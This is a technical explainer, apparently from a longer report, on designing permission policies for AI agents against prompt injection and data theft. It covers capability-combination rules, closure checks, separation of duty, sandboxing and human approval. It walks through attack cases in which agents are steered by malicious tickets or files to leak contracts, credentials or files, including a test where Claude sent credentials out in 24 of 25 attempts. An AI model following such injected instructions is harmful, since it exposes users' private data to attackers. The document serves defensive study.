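Most of these combinations won't need a rule, but someone has to check each one to find out which do. At one minute per combination, a reviewer would need about eight working weeks to check the pairs among 200 tools and more than ten years to check the sets of three. Adding one more tool would create 200 new pairs and 19,900 new sets of three.

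Rules about capability labels avoid this growth. Wang and colleagues use eight labels, which form only 28 pairs and 56 sets of three. Their ten forbidden patterns cover 1,520 skills, which form more than 1.15 million pairs. A reviewer has to label each new skill but doesn't have to write new rules for it.

The policy then depends on correct labels. A wrong label affects every combination that includes the tool, whereas a mistake in a list of tool pairs affects only one pair. If a reviewer doesn't realise that a page-opening tool can send data out, as with Atlassian's Rovo, no rule about outbound communication will apply to that tool.

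Automatic labelling makes many such mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' study, 26% of the text matches for the ability to start programs and 23% of those for reading environment variables were within 40 characters of a negating word. Some of these matches probably came from statements that the skill did not have the ability.

Labels also don't help with new kinds of danger. None of the eight covers untrusted content, and adding a ninth label for it would mean reviewing all 1,520 skills again.

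### Pairs of labels and pairs of tools

A "pairwise" check can mean a rule that names two labels or a procedure that examines two tools at a time. In the office agent, each label of the trifecta comes from a different tool, so a checker that examines two tools at a time will pass all six pairs. To find the problem, it has to check the labels pooled across the whole session.

Checking tools in pairs is enough only if every forbidden combination has at most two labels, because one or two tools can then supply the whole combination.

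Wang and colleagues propose a checker that runs when a user installs a skill. It pools the labels of all installed skills and looks for forbidden patterns that the new skill completes. It blocks the installation if any completed pattern is rated critical, and warns the user if the completed patterns are all less severe. It then lists the existing skills that form a forbidden pattern with the new one, along with the text behind each label. The check and the listing together took less than a millisecond per installation.

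The pooled check reports only patterns that the installed skills did not already match. So a user who has accepted a warning about file reading and outbound network access gets no new pooled warning about that pattern, even when installing a much riskier network skill.

Three of the policy's patterns have three labels, but each contains a shorter pattern that the policy also forbids. When the researchers removed each in turn, the number of flagged pairs stayed the same. The policy is in effect a list of seven pairwise deny rules. An audit rejected most of its matches, which shows how broad such rules can be.

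### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe when any one member is removed. If private data, untrusted content and outbound communication are unsafe together but any two of them are safe, the three form a minimal unsafe set. With code execution added, the set is still unsafe but no longer minimal, because removing code execution leaves the original three, which are still unsafe.

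This definition is useful when adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. Then a set is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set, which can be found by removing members for as long as the remainder stays unsafe. A list of all the minimal unsafe sets is therefore enough to block every unsafe set without blocking any safe one.

A list of forbidden pairs can be exact only if no minimal unsafe set has more than two members. If a minimal unsafe set has three members, every pair within it is safe by definition, so the list must either ban a safe pair or allow the unsafe three. A capability that is unsafe by itself needs a separate ban.

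With the three labels of the trifecta, there are eight possible subsets:

| Labels held | Trifecta rule | Rule against private data with outbound communication | Rules against all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any one label (four subsets) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Private data, untrusted content | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Private data, outbound communication | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
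| Untrusted content, outbound communication | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| All three | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| **Subsets banned** | **1 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

A rule against combining k labels bans one in 2^k of all possible label subsets, so a pair rule bans a quarter and a three-label rule bans an eighth. The share of real agents a rule blocks can be much higher or lower, because some labels are far more common than others.

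Whether the additional bans are mistakes depends on what the owner considers unsafe. The salary leak needed only access to private data and outbound communication. If the owner wants to prevent such leaks by controlling permissions, this pair is a minimal unsafe set and a rule banning it is exact. But the rule would also stop the agent from reading a document and emailing it to the right person. Meta's Rule of Two leaves the risk of such leaks, and Kirin's three-permission rules also leave gaps to avoid blocking ordinary apps.

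### Failures that need three parts

Some failures occur only when three parts are present. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that update their own memory, instructions, skills and tools. In its introductory example, a group may use the bank accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to that account, but together they do.

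The researchers tested sets of three updates on the model Qwen3-32B. They tested each set in eight versions: no updates, each update alone, each pair, and all three together. They kept only the sets for which the first seven versions were safe and the agent could still do its work. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 15 of 138 such sets caused a safety violation when all three updates were active. On Agent Security Bench, 3 of 578 did. A list of forbidden pairs could have prevented these 18 violations only by banning pairs that had been safe in the tests.

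Pairs of updates that were safe separately also failed together in 14.0% of cases on AgentDojo and 1.5% on Agent Security Bench. None of these experiments involved an attacker. The updates were not permissions, so the rates don't show how often three permissions are dangerous together when every pair is safe.

Testing every combination of updates quickly becomes impractical. If an agent has ten stored versions each of its memory, its instructions and its tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions from two or three of these components. One more version of any component adds 120. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that records groups that might interact and checks a group only when all its members are active. It checked 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions, and at most 1.27% of cases still failed.

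*Unsafe Only in Combination* also goes beyond pairs, representing each unsafe combination as a weighted group of capabilities. When a tool call is dangerous, the defence makes the least disruptive change to the call that satisfies its constraints. Across three sets of agent tests, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.03% to 1.18%.

### When one permission brings others

Some permissions bring others with them, so the labels used so far do not always cover everything a tool can do. If run_code runs scripts outside a sandbox, those scripts can read files and connect to the network, even though the tool's only label is "code execution".

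Suppose the company responds to the contract leak by removing read_files and send_mail from the office agent. The agent still has read_tickets and run_code, so its labels are "untrusted content" and "code execution". These labels do not match the trifecta, but an attacker could use a ticket to get the agent to run a script that reads the contracts and uploads them.

A checker can find this if the policy includes rules about what each capability makes possible:

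- **File rule:** code execution gives access to private data.
- **Network rule:** code execution gives network access.
- **Sending rule:** network access allows outbound communication.
- **Theft rule:** private data, untrusted content and outbound communication together allow data theft.

The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything in A plus everything these rules add. A is unsafe if cl(A) includes a forbidden outcome, in this case data theft.

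Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives an efficient way to calculate the closure. The program keeps a queue of capabilities to process, and a count for each rule of how many of its conditions are still missing. When a rule has none missing, the program adds its result to the queue, unless that capability has already been reached. For the reduced office agent, the queue starts with its two labels:

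| Capability processed | Change to the rules | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Theft rule: conditions missing fall from 3 to 2 | Nothing |
| Code execution | File rule and network rule: 1 to 0 | Private data, network access |
| Private data | Theft rule: 2 to 1 | Nothing |
| Network access | Sending rule: 1 to 0 | Outbound communication |
| Outbound communication | Theft rule: 1 to 0 | Data theft |
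| Data theft | None | Nothing |

The queue is now empty, and the closure includes data theft. The company removed two of the three tools used in the leak, but the agent can still steal the contracts.

Each capability enters the queue at most once, and each condition of a rule is counted off at most once. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k conditions per rule, the running time is O(n + mk), so it grows in proportion to the size of the policy. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with three conditions each, the program would process at most 1,000 capabilities and 15,000 conditions, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly.

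This also means that adding a tool takes little computation. The program puts the new tool's labels in the queue and continues from where it stopped, because everything the agent could already do remains possible. If the company removes a tool, the program can start over.

Closure is also easier to maintain than a handwritten list of unsafe sets. In the example, the minimal unsafe sets are:

- untrusted content and code execution
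- private data, untrusted content and outbound communication
- private data, untrusted content and network access

Now suppose the reviewer realises that network access also brings in untrusted content, since a script can download a web page that a stranger wrote. After adding that one rule, the minimal unsafe sets are:

- code execution alone
- private data and network access
- private data, untrusted content and outbound communication

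One new fact changes two of the three entries, and someone maintaining the list by hand would have to notice both changes. With closure, the reviewer adds one rule and the program works out the rest.

The method cannot represent a capability that makes an agent safer. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that under such rules, adding capabilities can make a safe set unsafe but never make an unsafe set safe. The method therefore can't express a policy that allows code execution only when a logging tool is present. Developers can still account for a sandbox by deleting the rules it makes untrue, such as the file and network rules.

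### What Spera proved about combining agents

Spera uses closure to show that two safe sets of capabilities can become unsafe when combined. In the smallest example, the only rule is that two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, together produce a forbidden one, f.

- The closure of {u₁} is {u₁}, which is safe.
- The closure of {u₂} is {u₂}, which is also safe.
- The closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

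The safe sets are not closed under union, so a company can't conclude that a group of agents is safe just because each agent passed a separate check. However, if a combination is safe, then each of its parts is safe, as Zhou and colleagues also show for skills.

Spera then gives a test for groups: agents with capability sets A₁, …, Aₙ are unsafe together exactly when A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ contains a minimal unsafe set. The divided office system fails this test because its two agents' pooled labels contain the trifecta. The test assumes that the agents can combine all their capabilities, which may not be true if they can't communicate freely.

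A longer combination can be split between two agents in more ways. *Safety as Computation* (2026), which uses the same framework, states that a rule with k conditions leading to a forbidden outcome creates at least 2^(k−1) − 1 unsafe pairs of agents. For the trifecta this gives three, because one agent can hold any one of the three labels while the other holds the remaining two.

These results follow quickly from the definitions. Spera calls his theorem the first formal proof for combinations of AI capabilities, but he does not present the small example as new mathematics. He acknowledges that logicians already knew of the effect and that security researchers had studied combined privileges for decades. Wang and colleagues cite McCullough, who showed in 1988 that connecting two secure systems can destroy a security property that each had on its own.

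### Does the theorem rule out pairwise rules?

Spera writes that "pairwise" models cannot detect the danger in the three-capability example. These models are graphs in which each arrow means that one capability is enough to produce another, so they can't express that u₁ and u₂ are both needed to produce f.

A pairwise deny rule against holding both u₁ and u₂ blocks the danger in this example and nothing else, because {u₁, u₂} is the only minimal unsafe set without f itself. A separate ban on f covers agents that are given it directly. The theorem shows that checking agents one at a time is not enough, but it doesn't show that lists of forbidden pairs fail. Showing that would require a third harmless capability, u₃, and a rule that produces f only from all three.

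The paper's main measurement doesn't settle the question either. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public datasets and found that 42.6% included a step with more than one requirement (47.4% in one dataset and 36.5% in the other). In the paper's example, a travel agent needs a user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price.

The 42.6% figure describes ordinary requirements in ordinary tasks, so it doesn't measure how many tasks are dangerous or how many dangers need three or more capabilities. It also depends partly on an automatic rule for identifying joint requirements. People who checked a tenth of the records largely agreed with one another, but Spera notes that the rule could systematically count too many or too few. He planned to repeat the measurement on two more datasets.

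### Two claims that do not hold

The second version of the paper also contains two incorrect mathematical claims. Neither affects the closure algorithm or the results about combining agents.

**Checking a minimal unsafe set is easy.** Spera, however, claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, and *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats this. Researchers know of no fast method for any coNP-complete problem. Finding one would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

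But there is a fast method for this problem:

1. Calculate cl(B). If it contains no forbidden outcome, B is safe, so it is not a minimal unsafe set.
2. Remove one member of B and calculate the closure of what is left. Put the member back and repeat this for each of the others.
3. If every one of these smaller sets is safe, B is minimal. If any is unsafe, it is not.

A set with 20 members needs at most 21 closure calculations, and each takes time proportional to the size of the policy. The problem therefore can't be coNP-complete unless P = NP.

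The error is in the proof's starting problem. One can prove that a problem is hard by showing that a solution to it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. Spera starts with the task of checking whether a given set is a minimal transversal. A transversal contains at least one member of every group in a collection, and it is minimal if no member can be removed without leaving some group unrepresented. This task is also easy, because one can confirm that the set includes a member of every group and then try removing each member in turn. The proof therefore doesn't show that the problem Spera derives from it is hard.

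**Capabilities don't always have diminishing returns.** Spera also claims that closure gain is submodular. Closure gain is the number of capabilities by which the closure grows when new ones are added. If it were submodular, a capability would never contribute more to a larger set than to a smaller one.

The paper's own three-capability example contradicts this. Starting with nothing:

- Adding u₁ gives a gain of 1.
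- Adding u₂ gives a gain of 1.
- Adding both gives a gain of 3, because f appears as well.

So u₂ contributes 1 on its own but 2 when added after u₁. Its contribution grows because the two capabilities together produce something that neither produces alone, which is what makes combinations dangerous. The proof relies on a theorem about rank functions, which have diminishing returns, but the example shows that the size of a closure is not always a rank function. *Safety as Computation* repeats the claim.

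The mistake matters because Spera uses it to justify a shortcut for choosing new capabilities. The shortcut repeatedly adds whichever capability gives the largest immediate gain. When gains are submodular, this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

Without submodularity, the shortcut's result can be much worse. Suppose an agent may add two capabilities. Two of the options each unlock one other capability, so each gives a gain of 2, counting itself. Another two unlock nothing separately but unlock 100 other capabilities together. The shortcut chooses the first two for a gain of 4, although the other two would have given 102. An auditor who ranked new tools by what each one added on its own would miss the most powerful combination in the same way.

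### Which problems are hard?

Checking a particular agent is easy, but listing every minimal unsafe set can be impossible in practice. Suppose data theft needs private data, untrusted content and outbound communication, and either of two tools can supply each one. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal unsafe sets of tools. With m requirements and two ways to meet each, there are at least 2^m. Twenty requirements give more than a million sets, even though 41 rules can describe them all (two for each requirement and one for the forbidden outcome).

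Spera states that a program can list the minimal unsafe sets in time polynomial in the size of the policy and the length of the list. He cites research on listing minimal transversals, but elsewhere in the same paper he calls that an open problem. Even if the claim is correct, listing a million sets still takes at least a million steps.

Finding the smallest unsafe set is also hard. If an attack has many requirements and each tool meets several of them, finding the fewest tools that meet them all is the set cover problem. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The rules in Spera's unsuccessful proof can be used to show this if the task is to find the smallest unsafe set rather than to check whether a given set is minimal.

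These limits matter less for small policies. Eight labels have only 256 subsets, so a program can calculate the closure of every one. Twenty labels have about a million, which is still manageable. Small unsafe sets are also easy to find in large policies. With 200 capabilities, a program could test every pair with 19,900 closure calculations and every set of three with another 1,313,400.

A company can also decide whether to approve an agent without the full list, by calculating the closure of that agent's capabilities and checking it for a forbidden outcome. The list would speed up repeated checks only if it were short.

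### When agents can change the permissions

Closure works with a fixed set of capabilities and rules. But some agents can install tools, start other agents or grant permissions, which makes it much harder to predict everything the system could eventually do.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied a general version of this problem in 1976. In their model, a table records the rights that each user or program has over each file and over other users and programs. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, makes one or more changes to the table, such as granting or deleting a right or adding a new file. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a table entry that lacked it before.

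Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* gives an example in which Alice owns a file but nobody has the right to read it. Only someone who owns a file and can read it may grant the right to read it. Since nobody can read anything at the start, no sequence of commands will let anyone do so, and the system is safe for the right to read.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that the safety question, whether a right can leak, is undecidable in general, so no program can answer it correctly for every possible system. The result applies to systems whose commands can carry out several operations and keep creating new users and files. If each command carries out only one operation, a program can always find the answer, but the problem is NP-complete, so it may take an impractically long time.

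Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the 1976 proof for single-operation commands. The proof assumed deletions could be ignored, but deleting a right can allow a later command to grant it again, which counts as a leak under the original definition. They corrected the proof, and the result still holds. They also showed that the general question remains undecidable under a more natural definition, in which a leak occurs if a right can appear somewhere it was absent at the start.

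Newer access-control systems can also be hard to analyse. Davies and colleagues (2025) show that the safety question for a model called next-generation access control is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Under further realistic assumptions, their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but real examples of mutually exclusive attributes, which nobody may hold at the same time, brought it close to its worst case. These exclusions closely resemble a list of forbidden pairs, so such a list can itself make it harder to predict how permissions will change.

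A company can still check its own agents. If the agents can't change their own permissions, a closure check is enough. If they can, the company can require a closure check before each change takes effect. Each check covers only the permissions the agents would have after that change, so nobody has to predict every later change.

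## Can the risk be removed by keeping permissions apart?

Keeping permissions apart prevents a leak only if nothing can carry data or instructions from one side to the other. Two agents that exchange unrestricted messages are as dangerous as one agent with all their tools. Many current products therefore use blunter limits, such as blocking network access or withholding secrets from the agent. These limits also block useful work, so makers often let users approve exceptions, and users approve nearly all of them.

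### Separation of duty

Separation of duty is the principle that a sensitive task should need more than one person, so that nobody can commit fraud alone. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, use the example of a company whose employees order goods, check the invoice, confirm the delivery and authorise the payment. The company might require at least three people for these four steps, and forbid anyone from both ordering the goods and authorising the payment.

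A static rule limits the permissions that people hold. Suppose a task needs the permissions p₁ to pₙ, and the company wants at least k people to take part. Then no k − 1 people may hold all the permissions between them:

P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ} for any users u₁ to uₖ₋₁,

where P(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds. With k = 2, this means that no single user may hold everything the task needs. If the "task" is stealing contracts, the office agent breaks the rule by itself.

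A dynamic rule limits what people do with their permissions. For example, the company's software could record who placed each order and stop that person from paying for it. Some systems assign permissions to roles, which are jobs such as Finance, and use a simpler rule that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues object that this doesn't separate duties, because a user can order goods in one session, log out, and pay for them in the next.

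Session limits work better for agents than for people, because a model that starts with a fresh context doesn't remember the previous session. But files and saved notes can still carry data between sessions. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a settings file from another project, and then to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so the agent publishes the key too. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Splitting the two requests between sessions would not have helped, because the key would still have been in the folder.

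Taking away one permission before granting another can fail in a similar way. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, loses the permission to order, gains the permission to pay, and pays for his own order. He never held both permissions at once. An agent that swaps its file tool for a mail tool during a session has the same problem, because the text of the files it read is still in its context.

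### Rules about conflicting roles

Companies often enforce static separation by making roles mutually exclusive. For example, nobody may belong to both Engineering and Finance. A program can quickly check whether anyone breaks these exclusions. Li and colleagues prove that checking whether the exclusions achieve their purpose is much harder. That problem is coNP-complete, even if each exclusion covers only two roles and the aim is just to stop any one person from completing the task.

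Permissions are hard to keep apart because several roles can provide the same one. In the purchasing example, both Engineering and Quality can order goods. If the company only bars people from holding both the Engineering and Finance roles, someone in Quality and Finance can still order goods and pay for them. This gap is easy to see with five roles, but not with hundreds. Agents have the same problem when several tools can send data out.

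The check is still often practical. Li and colleagues translate it into a standard logic problem that existing software usually solves quickly. A company needs to repeat the check only when the roles or their permissions change, not whenever it assigns someone to a role. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users but only 1,300 roles.

They also prove that if exclusions between roles can work at all, exclusions between pairs of roles are enough. These may forbid too much, as pairwise rules do for the lethal trifecta. But no exclusion can help if one role has every permission in the dangerous combination, just as separating tools can't remove the risk from a single tool that has all three parts of the trifecta.

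### The Chinese Wall policy

Under the Chinese Wall policy, what someone has already read determines what they may read next. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) described it for financial analysts, who must not advise a company if they know a competitor's secrets. The policy groups competing companies into conflict classes. An analyst may start with any company, but after reading Oil Company A's files, they can no longer open Oil Company B's. They can still open Bank A's files because the bank is in a different class.

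The computer records which files each analyst has read. It grants a request for a company's file if the analyst has already read files from that company, or has read nothing from that company's conflict class.

In the office agent, support tickets and company files could form a conflict class. Once the agent had read either one, it could not open the other in the same session, though it could still do either job. Invariant Labs' rule of one GitHub repository per session works similarly.

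The history has to cover everything that acts for the same user. Brewer and Nash warn that if the computer treated each program as a separate reader, an analyst could use two programs to read both oil companies' files. Likewise, an agent that had read a ticket could start a helper agent with an empty history and ask it for the contracts. The helper's history should therefore count as part of the first agent's.

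Two analysts can also get around the wall together. Suppose one can read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and the other about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's figures into the bank's files, the second can read them. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash let analysts write to a company's files only if they can't read any other company's data, except data disguised to hide which company it describes.

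Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, points out that this rule is very restrictive, since a user can write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's alternative adds walls to block indirect leaks. Under the original rule, an agent that had read one client's files could not update another client's records, even with unrelated information.

### Dividing tools between agents

Deciding how to divide tools between agents is a graph-colouring problem. Each tool is a point, and a line joins any two tools that must not be in the same agent. Each point's colour shows which agent gets that tool, so two points joined by a line must have different colours. The smallest number of colours that works is the smallest number of agents the company needs.

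Li and colleagues use this idea in one of their proofs, with roles as points, exclusions as lines and users as colours. Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete, but deciding whether two are enough is easy. An algorithm can colour one point, give its neighbours the other colour, and continue until every point has a colour or two neighbours have the same colour.

For the office agent, the answer depends on the policy:

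- **Ban only private data with outbound communication.** One line joins read_files and send_mail, so two agents are enough.
- **Ban every pair in the trifecta.** Lines join read_files, read_tickets and send_mail in a triangle, so the company needs three agents.
- **Ban only the full trifecta.** No two tools conflict, but the three must not all have the same colour. Two agents are enough.

Any of these agents can also have the run_code tool if its scripts run in a sandbox without access to company files or the network. Outside a sandbox, run_code can provide all three parts of the trifecta by itself, so dividing the tools among agents can't make it safe.

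The Chinese Wall is a special case in which every company in a conflict class conflicts with all the others in that class. Brewer and Nash prove that covering every company takes at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest class, so five competing car makers need at least five analysts. More can be needed if analysts choose their companies freely. For example, if all five also choose Oil Company A, none of them may then read Oil Company B's files.

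### Messages can restore the combination

A correct colouring is not enough if the agents can talk freely. The company's earlier division failed when one agent read both tickets and files and asked the other to send the mail. Suppose it tries again, with read_tickets and send_mail in a support agent and read_files in a records agent. The result depends on which messages can pass between them:

| Messages between the agents | What a malicious ticket can do |
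|---|---|
| None | It can't reach the contracts, but the support agent can't answer genuine questions about them either |
| Support agent to records agent only | It can influence an agent that reads contracts, but that agent can't send them out |
| Records agent to support agent only | If the records agent sends contract text, the ticket can get the support agent to mail it |
| Both directions | It can get the support agent to request the contracts and then mail them |

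If the two agents can send each other any message, together they can do everything the original agent could. The second row is safer because an employee can read the records agent's answer and decide what to send. But the employee is then doing the work that the company wanted the agent to do.

The company could also restrict what the messages contain. For example, the records agent could return only a contract's expiry date, and only to the customer who signed it. Adding a free-text "comments" field would let instructions and private data through again. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) notes that an agent can isolate untrusted content by passing on structured facts instead of raw text, but it also warns that a receiving agent may trust another agent's output too much.

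### Taking away one part of the combination

The task often determines which permission a designer can remove. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an agent that reviews code from strangers. It has to read untrusted content, so the designer should remove its access to secrets or to the network instead. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* gives three more examples:

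| Agent | What it needs | What the designer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private details | Bookings and payments need the user's confirmation, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has written itself |
| Web researcher | Web pages and the ability to fill in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins |
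| Internal coding agent | Company systems and the ability to change them | The agent reads only material from authors that the company trusts |

An agent's permissions can also change during a session. *Agents Rule of Two* describes an agent that first uses the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the context may by then contain both an attacker's instructions and private data, so restoring communication would complete the dangerous combination.

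The office agent's first call to read_files could switch off send_mail for the rest of the session. The agent could still read a ticket, check the contract and draft a reply, but a person would have to send it. That first call should also stop the agent from changing any files or notes that a later session could read, since the contract's contents could reach that session through them.

The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a similar switch. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase that can use the network to install software and access any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline by default. A malicious web page can't steer the model during setup, because the model isn't in control yet. A malicious software package that runs during setup might still steal the secrets, as one did at a later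 stage of the Cline attack.

Users can turn the agent's network access back on. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that this risks prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets, and advises users to allow only the domains and types of request that the task needs.

### Why code needs limits on both files and networks

An agent that runs code needs limits on both files and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for instance by editing a start-up file that the user's computer later runs outside the sandbox.

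Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets commands change files only in the current project folder. Network requests go through a proxy, a separate program that checks the destination. The operating system enforces both limits on every program that a command starts, so a script can't avoid them by launching another script.

The cloud version of Claude Code also keeps GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. The agent sends each change to a proxy, which checks that the change is going to the permitted branch before adding the real credential. The agent can therefore use the credential only to update that branch, and cannot read or steal it.

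These limits also work when no untrusted content is involved. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a harmful prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did both in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking access to either the credentials or the outside address would have prevented this, but a filter for suspicious documents or a ban on untrusted content would not have, because the request came from the user.

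### Approved destinations can still leak

A list of approved destinations is less restrictive than cutting off the network, but every service on the list may offer a way to send data out. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, needed access to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain an attacker's access key for those servers and instructions for Claude to upload the user's files with it. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved, and the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account.

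Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own access token. It now treats approving a domain as permitting everything the agent can do there. By that standard, approving GitHub permits public pull requests, which is how the data leaked in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

### What separation costs

The strongest limits remove features that users want. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode in February 2026 and began to roll it out widely in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the mode also disables features including agent mode, deep research and file downloads.

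OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed it but quoted OpenAI's warning that it doesn't stop prompt injection itself. Instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

Separation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the part that manages the conversation and chooses tools out of the virtual machine, and kept only code execution inside. According to an Anthropic support page, web requests and some connected tools now also run on the user's device, under separate permission rules, so a reviewer can't assume that the virtual machine's network limits cover those tools.

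There are few measurements of these benefits and drawbacks. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code, because the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless command. That figure reflects a gain in convenience but doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly disable a sandbox that has no network access, because it gets in the way of their work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards tools with less oversight.

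### Do people read what they approve?

Human approval is the usual fallback when an agent needs the whole combination, but people are poor at spotting dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because most commands are probably safe, but the difference suggests that users read plans more closely than individual commands.

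Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

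Auto mode, an automated check in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943 and still let 110 dangerous commands through.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users and their organisations mostly chose the mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

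In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Auto mode could serve as the alternative to human approval that Meta's rule allows, but it still missed 7% of the attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, after Anthropic had strengthened it against them. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

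Trajectory Labs separately tested prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without auto mode, so most of that resistance came from the models.

Even an attentive reviewer needs to know what an action would do. OpenAI advises companies to show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. A reviewer who sees only that the office agent wants to use send_mail can't tell whether the message contains a contract. By the time the reviewer sees the request, the agent also already has access to the contract, which might leak by another route even if the reviewer rejects the message.

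The UT Austin slides recommend prompting the user only before actions that are hard to undo, such as uploading data or publishing code, and letting the agent edit project files freely. Fewer prompts should help people concentrate, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to tire.

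## What do information-flow rules see that permission lists miss?

An information-flow policy restricts which data may reach which sinks, rather than which permissions an agent may hold. It can therefore allow one email and block another that uses the same permissions, depending on where the data came from and where it is going. To enforce the policy, software has to track data through every step, including steps where a secret only influences a decision. People also have to decide when private data may leave, because never releasing any would stop ordinary work.

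Suppose the original office agent, with all its tools, runs two sessions. In the first, an employee asks it to read a customer's ticket about an invoice and mail the customer's contract to a colleague, whose address the employee types into the request. In the second, the employee only asks it to deal with the ticket, and the agent mails the contract to an address it finds in the ticket. Both sessions use read_tickets, read_files and send_mail, so a list of forbidden combinations has to allow both or ban both.

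A list of approved recipients could also tell these two sessions apart, though it would not have caught the salary summary.

### Labels that follow the data

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave a mathematical account of such policies. Every file, variable or user has a label, which describes data and is unrelated to the capability labels on tools. The policy defines an order between labels: A → B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. It also defines an operation, ⊕, that gives the label of combined data. If a program calculates something from data labelled A₁ to Aₙ and stores it in a place labelled B, the policy requires

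A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

The combined label is the join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of the originals. Denning argues that no other choice would be consistent. Data must be able to flow into results calculated from it, so A → A ⊕ B. And if A and B may each flow to C, a program could copy both to C and combine them there, so banning the combination from flowing to C would achieve nothing. A finite set of labels with a lowest label and a join for every pair forms a lattice, which gives the model its name.

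The office agent needs a label with two parts. One part records secrecy (public or private) and the other records trust (trusted or untrusted). Data may flow from public to private and from trusted to untrusted, but not back. A join is private if either original is private, and untrusted if either is untrusted:

| Data | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request, with the colleague's address | Public | Trusted |
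| The ticket, with the stranger's address | Public | Untrusted |
| The contract | Private | Trusted |
| Anything derived from both the ticket and the contract | Private | Untrusted |

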